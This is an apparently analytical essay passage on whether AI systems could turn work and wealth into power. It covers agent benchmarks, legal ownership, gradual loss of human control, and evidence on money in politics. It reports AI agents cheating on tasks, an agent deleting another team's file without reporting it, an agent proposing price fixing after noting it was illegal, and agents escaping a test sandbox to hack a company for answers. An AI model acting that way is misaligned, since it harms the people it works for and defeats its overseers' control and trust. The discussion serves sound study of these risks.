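The tests restrict agents in ways that could hide much of their advantage. An agent with one vending machine and $500 has little room for a brilliant business strategy and can't move into a more profitable trade. The agents in Project Deal had only a short interview from which to learn what their owners wanted. On the *Remote Labor Index*, an agent can't build up regular clients or spend its earnings on better tools for later jobs. Researchers also usually test one agent at a time, whereas a company could run thousands of copies and move each one wherever it earned most.

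Other features of these tests could make the edge look larger than it is. Solo Vending-Bench has no competitors, and a simulated supplier may accept a story that a real one would check against its own records. Simulated customers can't post a warning online or take the shop to court. In one run, Opus 5 identified that fixing prices might break US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. In a real market, that could bring its owner a prison sentence or fines that wipe out years of profits. Real businesses also pay rent, tax and wages, while an experimental shop often gets its space and much of its human help free.

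None of the agents kept what it earned. The balances in Vending-Bench were only scores, and the money from Project Deal went to the employees. These tests therefore measure the advantage that a more capable model gives to whoever uses it.

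## Ownership, delegation and who keeps what an AI earns

An AI agent can make excellent decisions and gain nothing from them, because the law treats it as property, not as a person. It cannot own money, sign a contract in its own name or sue a customer who refuses to pay. In 2022 an American appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a human can be the inventor on a patent.

AI systems will probably not receive wages either. Grace reasons that they don't need pay to motivate them to do the work they were trained for, and that people will own and run them. Most people who start with nothing begin to acquire property through wages. If all the proceeds go to owners, AI systems are at a severe disadvantage, and there is less reason to expect them to gain power gradually. They might still gain a little influence through their work. In Grace's example, a system that writes advertisements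 words them to slightly further its own aims as well.

Ownership is the legal right to a resource, while effective control is the practical ability to decide how to use it. An AI system that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money, whoever legally owns it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might let software run a company with no human members. The founder would set up the company, bind it to follow the software's decisions, and leave. Other scholars, including Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would allow this.

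### People with AI tools

Grace points out that a person's power varies enormously with their place in society, including whether others employ them, listen to them or pay them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. People could decide to give AI systems very little social standing. In one of Grace's scenarios, AI systems cannot own property or vote, and almost everyone treats them with suspicion, so they gain little power however clever they are. The danger is that they are persuasive and might talk people into handing them power by presenting themselves as an oppressed minority.

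People can also use AI tools to match much of what an AI agent can do. Grace lists three advantages that the agent might keep. First, it may be impossible to train some abilities without producing an agent, so there would be no equivalent tool. Second, an agent can keep the final goal in view throughout, while a tool works on one part of the problem. Third, using one's own abilities is smoother than operating a tool, though this matters mainly for quick, minor tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but has no advantage in a large financial decision, where anyone would use a calculator.

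The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), denying that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people who have its help. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Boyd and colleagues, they attribute human power to accumulated knowledge and tools, and they count AI as another tool.

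Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people are slow. In chess, a human with an AI partner can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think that few important tasks depend on speed like this, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. The first prediction has held so far, since the best AI forecasters are about level with the best humans. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because better data, training and tools keep improving it.

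A commenter on Grace's essay replied that if AI is better than a human at working with AI, then two AI systems will beat a human with one, and the human becomes a "third wheel". This is roughly what happened in chess. In other fields, a person may contribute something that a second AI system lacks, such as knowledge of what a client wants or the legal authority to sign. But someone who contributes only a signature is no longer meaningfully using AI as a tool.

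### The cost of distrust

Employers also have reason to distrust AI systems, because nobody understands them well enough to be sure what they value or how they will behave. Grace argues that a system whose aims differ slightly from its owner's does the job slightly less well, and that even a system with exactly the right aims is a risky purchase if nobody can verify them. If AI agents are only a little better than people with tools, people may keep the jobs where trust matters.

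The size of this handicap varies greatly between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting the deletion. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

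An example shows how much these differences could matter to an owner. Suppose a task earns the owner $5 if the agent does it honestly and costs the owner $100 if the agent cheats unnoticed. The owner can pay $2 to check the work, and can throw it away if the agent cheated.

| Share of tasks on which the agent cheats | Average result without checking | Average result with checking | Owner's best choice |
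|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Gain of $4.16 | Gain of $2.96 | Delegate without checking |
| 4.1% | Gain of $0.70 | Gain of $2.80 | Delegate and check |
| 62.8% | Loss of $60.94 | Loss of $0.14 | Do not delegate |

Gray Swan designed its scenarios to detect cheating, so models may cheat at quite different rates in everyday work. Buyers can also choose among models, so distrust may hold back the least honest ones far more than AI in general.

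An owner who trusts an honest agent enough to stop checking it is also exposed to its rare failures. An agent that cheats on 0.8 per cent of tasks has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the worry that such cheating would do more harm where more is at stake. InternetUA describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Like some trusted bookkeepers, a model that behaves well on small tasks might still misbehave when it has much more to gain.

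### How control can move while ownership stays put

Owners often lose control of what they own even when no AI is involved. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means classed 44 per cent of the 200 largest American non-financial companies as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder owned enough to direct them. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed what this costs owners in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Owners pay to monitor managers, managers spend money to reassure owners, and some loss remains because preventing all of it would cost more than it saved.

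The managers had control but received little of the money. Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated in 1990 that chief executives of large American companies gained about $3.25 for every $1,000 they added to shareholders' wealth. An AI manager could likewise control a fortune without keeping any of it.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) extends this kind of delegation to all of society. If AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, or just cheaper or faster, people will give them most decisions in which competence matters, and humans will lose control of the future. In a single company, it might happen like this:

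1. The owner asks an AI agent for advice and usually follows it, because the results are good.
2. The owner stops overruling the agent. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the agent is right 95 per cent of the time and the owner 80 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the agent is right 83 per cent of the time, so overruling it usually makes things worse.
3. Approval becomes a formality. The agent makes thousands of decisions a day, and competitors who don't wait for a human to approve each one act sooner.
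4. The employees who used to do the work leave or get out of practice, until only another AI system can judge how well the agent is doing.
5. The owner still holds the shares, collects the dividends and can dismiss the agent, but cannot run the company without it or tell whether a replacement would be better.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher quoted by AI Impacts, compares people who train AI systems much smarter than themselves to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. Many adults want to run it for him, but interviews, work trials and references don't help him much, because a capable fraud would do as well in them as an honest candidate.

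Owners of AI systems have some options that the child lacks. They can put a candidate through thousands of trials, study its internal workings, and have other AI systems check its work. But two checkers are much less useful if they tend to miss the same things. If each misses one theft in ten and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model might miss the same thefts, in which case together they would still miss one in ten.

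Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if a human must approve every decision, either the approval becomes a formality or the company loses out to a less safe competitor. They recommend other controls, including audits, real-time monitoring, limits on what an agent can access, actions that people can reverse, and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones. They expect companies to want such controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. In self-driving cars, for example, Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after neglecting safety, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and accept that market discipline offers little protection if a company can do catastrophic damage before it goes out of business.

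But car crashes are easy to see. Customers and regulators would have much more trouble noticing an agent that earned good profits while gradually making itself impossible to replace.

AI Impacts itself counters that people don't generally seem to lose power by having software that is far better than they are, even if it makes many "decisions" for them. A driver who follows a satnav still chooses the destination. This comparison is reassuring as long as owners set the goals and can judge whether the agent has met them. It is less reassuring when a company's owner also relies on the agent to decide what the company should try to do.

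In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should delegate to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view cite self-driving cars, saying it is logical for people to drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, but he has also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human control.

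Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, interprets this reply as separating the question of whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of the work and decision-making that people do now. If the delegation argument is right, handing over more work and decisions could gradually lead to machines governing people without anyone having voted on it. Anthropic already delegates much of its coding. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That figure doesn't show who makes larger decisions, such as what to build.

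### Why corporations have not taken over

Grace objects that the case for AI risk would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power, and do things far beyond any individual's ability. They can also own property and sign contracts, which AI systems have no legal right to do, and they can outlive their founders. They cause real problems, but people mostly keep them under control. Anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous therefore has to explain the difference. Grace suggests three possibilities: corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent, they may not be smart enough to be as dangerous, or they may not be coherent enough.

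Dependence on people is probably the most important check on a corporation. It needs staff who can refuse orders, go on strike or talk to the press, and directors who can go to prison. If AI agents did the work, far fewer people would be in a position to object. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine AI replacing a company's junior staff, then its managers, and finally its chief executive, though they call this last stage their most speculative. Such a company would combine a corporation's legal rights with an AI system's abilities.

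Shareholders and governments also control some corporations better than others. The East India Company conquered much of India with an army at times twice the size of Britain's, while its shareholders and parliament were months away by sea. People still ran the company, however. The corporation objection is therefore a good argument against the claim that any powerful organisation with the wrong goals will take over, but it is weaker evidence about organisations that hardly need people, because no large one has ever existed.

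### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the point about dependence to economies, cultures and states. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people because they can't work without human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, so making each one do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

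In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for work has long been about 60 per cent. Most consumers can influence what is produced only because they earn wages. Governments have also needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate citizens and listen to them. Firms that insist on close human oversight of AI may lose to firms that don't, and people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make replacing them even more attractive.

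Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose people direct all spending today, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, and the part they direct grows by 3 per cent. After 30 years, people spend 2.4 times as much as today but direct only 14 per cent of the economy. In the absolute kind, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford even necessities.

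Falling wages alone would not produce either result. If people own the AI companies, they receive the profits and can spend them as they like. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution could keep people well off, but expect decisions about the money to pass to AI systems anyway. Their conclusion therefore depends on owners losing effective control. If owners keep that control, influence shifts from some people to others.

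*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of human disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. AI companies depend on investors, customers, electricity and public tolerance, and mass unemployment could cut off several of these before machines could run the economy without us. The objection is weaker against relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but their share of power shrinks, because people who are getting richer every year have less reason to revolt.

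### The intelligence curse and unequal access

If people keep control of AI, it matters which people. Drago and Laine argue that AI will shift returns from workers to the owners of AI and of the things it needs, such as land, energy and computing power. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. If the employee costs $50,000, the saving is $40,000, and competition determines who gets it. If many companies sell similar systems, the price stays low and the employer keeps the saving until its own competitors force it to pass some on to customers. If only one company sells a system that good, it can charge almost $50,000. In every case, the employee loses the wage and the AI system doesn't receive it.

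Drago and Laine call the political result the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. In their account, powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because they generate taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on oil money needs productive citizens less, and one that lived on taxes from AI companies would need them even less. Oil runs out and takes some workers to extract, while AI could replace those workers too, and perhaps soldiers and police.

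The record of oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Yet between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute generous welfare in states like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no association between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule.

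So rulers who don't need their people may neglect them, but this is far from certain. Drago and Laine also deny that the curse is inevitable, though they expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts less of a threat. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

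Access to AI agents may also be unequal. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between inequalities in whether people have agents, how good those agents are, and how many they can run. These advantages multiply, since a firm with a thousand excellent agents can attempt things that nobody could do with one mediocre agent. Large firms can also use their private data to improve their agents, and better agents attract more customers, who provide more data. Companies that control payment systems or databases can decide whose agents can use them.

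Cheap agents could also narrow existing gaps. They could help poor people claim benefits, let shoppers compare every offer, and give a small business abilities that used to require a department. Several studies of earlier AI tools found that they helped less experienced workers most, although Sharp and colleagues doubt that we can assume the same of agents that do entire jobs. Much of the effect depends on the task. A cheap agent may fill in a benefits form as well as an expensive one, but in a lawsuit or a price negotiation, a small difference in quality between the two sides' agents can determine who gets the money.

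## How money and property are turned into influence

The argument's third premise is that wealth gives its holder influence over what happens, whether the proceeds of AI go to its owners, to governments or to the AI systems themselves. This premise is easiest to test where the law holds and nobody can take other people's property by force. There, people can use their wealth to buy things or to try to change what others decide.

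### The case in which wealth equals influence

In one idealised market, a person's share of the wealth measures their influence exactly. The market sells everything people want, everyone takes prices as given, and nobody's consumption affects anyone else. All buyers have logarithmic preferences, as Charlotte and David did, so they spend a fixed fraction of their money on each good whatever it costs. Let $w_i$ be person $i$'s share of the wealth, $a_{ik}$ the fraction of it that they spend on good $k$, and $x_{ik}$ the amount they get. The market then hands out goods exactly as a planner would who wanted to make

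$$\sum_i w_i \sum_k a_{ik}\ln x_{ik}$$

as large as possible. The number that multiplies each person's satisfaction is their welfare weight, and here it is their share of the wealth.

To see why, suppose the planner gives person $i$ a little more of good $k$. The sum rises by $w_i a_{ik}/x_{ik}$ per unit. At the best allocation this rate must be the same for everyone who gets any of the good, since otherwise the planner could increase the sum by moving some of it between them. If we call this shared rate $p_k$, then $p_k x_{ik} = w_i a_{ik}$, which is what person $i$ would spend on the good in a market where its price was $p_k$.

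Suppose there are 100 tonnes of timber and 100 of grain, and Charlotte has a tenth of the wealth. If everyone divides their spending equally between the two goods, she gets 10 tonnes of each. If she buys only timber while the others still divide theirs equally, she pushes up its price and gets about 18 tonnes and no grain, which is still a tenth of everything by value. Her tastes can also change what people produce. If workers can switch freely between the two goods, output moves to 110 tonnes of timber and 90 of grain.

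With other preferences, a person's welfare weight is no longer proportional to their wealth. If David owns the other nine tenths and both have $\gamma = 2$ instead of 1, his welfare weight is 81 times hers, though he gets only nine times as many goods.

### Dams, neighbours and things money can't buy

When a decision is all-or-nothing, such as whether to dam a valley, a tenth of the wealth can bring no influence or a good deal, depending on who holds the rest. Suppose the valley's owners decide by majority, with votes in proportion to wealth, as shareholders do. Charlotte has a tenth and wants the dam. If David has the other nine tenths, her vote never affects the result. If nine other people have a tenth each and are equally likely to be for or against, her vote decides the result when exactly five of them are in favour, which happens about 25 per cent of the time. With 51 per cent of the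 wealth, she would always get her way.

If a government makes the decision, the rich side may also win because it is easier to organise. Suppose the dam is worth $1 million to Charlotte and costs each of 100,000 villagers $20. Together the villagers would lose twice as much as she would gain, but none of them has much reason to spend a day fighting over $20, while she could sensibly spend a large sum on lobbyists. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) makes this point about small groups with large stakes.

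Owners also affect people who take no part in their deals. When a company buys land for a noisy plant, the price reflects what the buyer and seller want, but not what the neighbours would pay to keep the area quiet. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the neighbours and the company would reach a bargain if bargaining cost nothing. Bargaining with thousands of neighbours is expensive, so an owner with fairly little property can change many people's lives without compensating them.

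Other things are unavailable to buyers because selling them is illegal, as with votes and verdicts in most countries, or because nobody knows how to supply them. Wentworth's *Three Notions of “Power”* gives the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774 despite his wealth and authority. The same year, an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his family by infecting them with cowpox, two decades before Edward Jenner made the method known. Louis could have paid any doctor in Europe, but he couldn't tell which of them, if any, had a real remedy.

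Wentworth separates this ability to get a result from bargaining power, which is mostly money, and from dominance, which is other people's obedience. A person can have a lot of one and little of another. Kevin Systrom, for example, became very rich when Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, but his company had only 13 employees. A commenter replied that as intelligence becomes cheap, people will rarely lack the knowledge they need, so dominance will matter more, because law and taxes depend on it. If the commenter is right, a rich owner of very capable AI would not lack knowledge as Louis XV did, but might still have to answer to someone with more dominance.

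### Influence that takes nothing from others

A market can work like Grace's world of red cubes, in which one agent wants redness and the other wants cubes. Suppose Charlotte wants only timber, David wants only grain, and 100 tonnes of each are already in store. Charlotte has just a tenth of the wealth, but she gets all the timber because David doesn't bid for any, so more money wouldn't help her.

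David and Charlotte come into conflict if workers can produce either grain or timber. David's money then draws nine tenths of the workers into growing grain, and Charlotte gets only 20 tonnes of timber out of a possible 200. How much one party loses when another gains therefore depends partly on how easily labour, land and energy can move between uses.

### What political scientists mean by power

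In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He measured it as a difference between two probabilities:

$$M = P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A acts}) - P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A does not act}).$$

In the valley with ten equal owners, the dam has a 50 per cent chance of approval if Charlotte supports it and about a 25 per cent chance if she opposes it, so her power over the decision, $M$, is about 25 percentage points. Dahl imagined someone who stands on a street corner and silently commands the cars to keep to the right. That person's $M$ is zero because the cars would have kept to the right anyway.

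Dahl treated resources as only the base of power, and they have no effect until someone uses them. Peter Morriss, following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, uses the term "vehicle fallacy" for the mistake of equating a power with whatever gives rise to it. Anyone who measures power by counting dollars or tanks makes this mistake if they leave out what the owner can do with them, to whom, and on which issues.

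Having more options can't make the best attainable outcome worse, but the holder may still use them badly. Tarsney also proves that we can't always rank positions by power without knowing what the agent wants. A million dollars and a seat in parliament each open up options that the other doesn't, so which gives more power depends on the holder's aims. Ranking is less difficult for an agent close to absolute power, who can do almost anything that agents in other positions could.

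Other writers thought Dahl's approach missed power that leaves no visible decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that powerful people can keep an issue off the agenda. Steven Lukes added in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that they may shape what others want, so that no conflict arises. Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to lobby, and Crenson attributed much of the delay to its reputation. His explanation is plausible but hard to prove from two cities that differed in other ways.

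People can also get what they want without having any power. In his 1980 essay *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?*, Brian Barry divided a person's chance of success into luck, which is the chance that they would get what they want without trying, and the amount they add by trying. People living comfortably under the rule of benevolent AI systems would be lucky in this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people remain prosperous.

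### Campaign spending

Candidates who spend more usually win, but donors like to back likely winners, and attractive candidates draw both money and votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network of super PACs (committees that can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates). An industry newsletter reported that Fairshake had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, a result that coin tosses would match or beat 41 per cent of the time.

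In 1994, Steven Levitt compared elections to the US House of Representatives in which the same two candidates had faced each other more than once. Because the candidates' lasting strengths and weaknesses were the same each time, he could compare changes in the vote with changes in spending. He found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars (roughly $250,000 today) gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. Rematches are unusual, though, and voters already know both candidates, so a newcomer's first advertisements may have a much larger effect. Alan Gerber's 1998 study of Senate races, which used a different statistical method, found that spending had a large enough effect for incumbents' usual advantage in money to matter.

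Experiments suggest that campaign spending persuades voters most when they have no party label to go by. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. They found effects in primaries and ballot measure votes. Fairshake and its allies also did best in primaries. White calculates that crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and run-offs, of which $30.8 million backed winners.

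The general election went much worse for the crypto and AI groups. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate, and he won. As of 4 November, the side that crypto and AI money supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the spending at $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners. These losses show that a very large sum can fail to win an election, though the candidates might have lost by more without it.

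AI companies and their investors funded both sides of some elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, while the other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. In the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but Leading the Future may have gained nothing in policy, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

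### Lobbying and access to officials

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies give so little if contributions buy policy. American defence firms contributed about $13 million in the 2000 election cycle, when the government was spending about $134 billion a year on defence procurement. If donations reliably won contracts, firms would surely give much more. The researchers also reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of cases, contributions had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. They concluded that most donors give for the same reasons people take part in politics generally, and that legislators vote according to their party, beliefs and constituents.

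But a recorded vote is only the last step, and a donor may care more about a sentence in a long bill or a bill that never gets a vote. Being able to talk to the people in charge helps donors influence these earlier stages. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donating makes this access easier to get. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting about a bill and randomly varied how it described the people who would attend, all of whom had donated. When the request called them local constituents, 2.4 per cent of offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, compared with 12.5 per cent when it called them local campaign donors.

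Because the wording was assigned at random, either the label or chance must have caused the difference. The percentages represent only about three offices out of 127 and eight out of 64, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than five. The experiment also did not track what happened after the meetings, so nobody knows whether those donors changed anyone's mind.

Lobbying can pay even if it barely changes a law's chances of passing, because so much money may depend on a single law. Karam Kang studied energy bills in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008 and estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, yet earned an average return of over 130 per cent. A company that would gain $500 million from a clause, for example, could spend $1 million to raise the clause's chances by half a percentage point and expect to get back $2.5 million. In Dahl's terms the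 company has very little power over the decision, even though its lobbying is very profitable. Good returns from lobbying are therefore weak evidence that the rich get most of the laws they want.

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more resources was hardly more likely to win. One reason is that big businesses often oppose one another. Another is that most of the issues ended with no change, and the laws already in place may reflect the influence of money in earlier decades. Owners who are content with existing law need only block changes, which is usually easier than passing them.

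### Whose preferences become policy

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined the combined results of this activity in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the government adopted each within four years. They then estimated how adoption depended on support among people with middle incomes, support among those at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of major interest groups. With each measure scaled from 0 to 1, the estimates were 0.03 for middle-income people, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and 45 per cent of those that four fifths supported.

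The evidence isn't strong enough to support news reports that the United States was an oligarchy, partly because the two income groups mostly want the same things. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Omar Bashir's simulations showed that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens when their views overlap this much with those of the affluent. Gilens and Page's model also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

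Gilens and Page could answer that winning half the disagreements is a lot for a tenth of the population. Barry's distinction between luck and power also helps their case, because middle-income people who get what they want only when the affluent agree are merely lucky. But because the two groups' preferences overlap, it is very difficult to tell which group the government was responding to.

The study is also weak evidence about the very rich. Someone at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, hardly enough to fund a political campaign. Large surveys include too few billionaires to analyse, and the argument about AI concerns concentrations of wealth far greater than even a billionaire's.

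### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. The companies that want these centres are among the richest in the world, but they lost all but one of the votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents prohibited such projects and recalled three city commissioners (Ali, 2026, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*). According to Stanciuc, the three commissioners, including the mayor, had backed Meta's project. Ballotpedia (2026) counted four earlier measures in 2026 that also went against data centres.

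The national tallies count measures won and lost, not dollars spent on each side, and a rich industry may spend little on a vote in a small town. The results are therefore a poor test of how well campaign money works. They do show that being rich was not enough to win in the type of vote where experiments suggest persuasion is easiest. *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) describes business groups in Janesville, Wisconsin, campaigning against a measure that requires a public vote on any plan worth over $450 million at a former car factory. The measure passed with 63 per cent of the vote.

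The industry's one success is a weak example of money winning. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a measure for stricter review of large projects by 325 votes to 105. The measure would not have affected the data centre already approved there, and the mayor denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres. The measure's supporters blamed a campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

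Developers also tried to pay for consent directly. DeForest, a suburb of Madison, Wisconsin, turned down a $12 billion data center even though its developer had offered wider-ranging community investments and protections than any before it (Kertscher 2026, *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*). A larger offer might have succeeded, or it might have increased opposition. In a Swiss survey published by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee in 1997, 51 per cent of residents said they would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes, but only 25 per cent said so when the question included generous yearly compensation. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) similarly reports that President Trump's "data center dividend" appeared to have backfired.

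Much of the anger at data centres was about side effects. Mahoney (2026) names utility costs and pollution in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. The buyer and seller of a site can ignore these effects, but a ballot gives the neighbours a say that doesn't depend on their wealth.

The industry still has some influence over where it builds. Measures reach the ballot mainly in places where people are already angry, and some are only advisory. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 per cent voted against data centres, but the result didn't bind the council (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). Most American communities don't hold public votes on development, and there companies can deal with officials. Holtzclaw (2026), in *Big Tech Spending Big to Battle Data Center Backlash*, reports that utilities and technology firms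 were spending millions on lobbying in California while its legislature considered several bills to regulate data centres. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies get their way most easily on technical matters that few voters follow, and lose much of this advantage once the public takes an interest. That fits the contrast between a tax exemption and a referendum. It also means that influence bought while few voters are watching can disappear quickly. In Texas, the governor who had overseen the building boom lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on new data centres.

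A company refused by one town can usually try another, so it doesn't need to win most of these votes. It has more trouble if whole states refuse. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity.

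## Force, seizure and the limits of wealth

A company that loses a vote on a data centre usually accepts the result, because the police and courts would stop it from building anyway. They also stop other people from stealing its computers. Owners therefore rely on force they don't control, and most economic models, including the markets in which Charlotte and David trade, assume that this force is in place. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews models without this assumption. In these models, people can gain by seizing what others have made, so everyone has to decide how to divide their resources between producing things and seizing or guarding them.

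### How effort affects the chance of winning

These models need a *contest success function*, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from what each side puts into the fight. Economists also use such formulas to study sport, tournaments and lobbying, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions*. In a common version, if the two sides put in efforts $F_1$ and $F_2$, the first side wins with probability

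$$p_1 = \frac{F_1^m}{F_1^m + F_2^m}.$$

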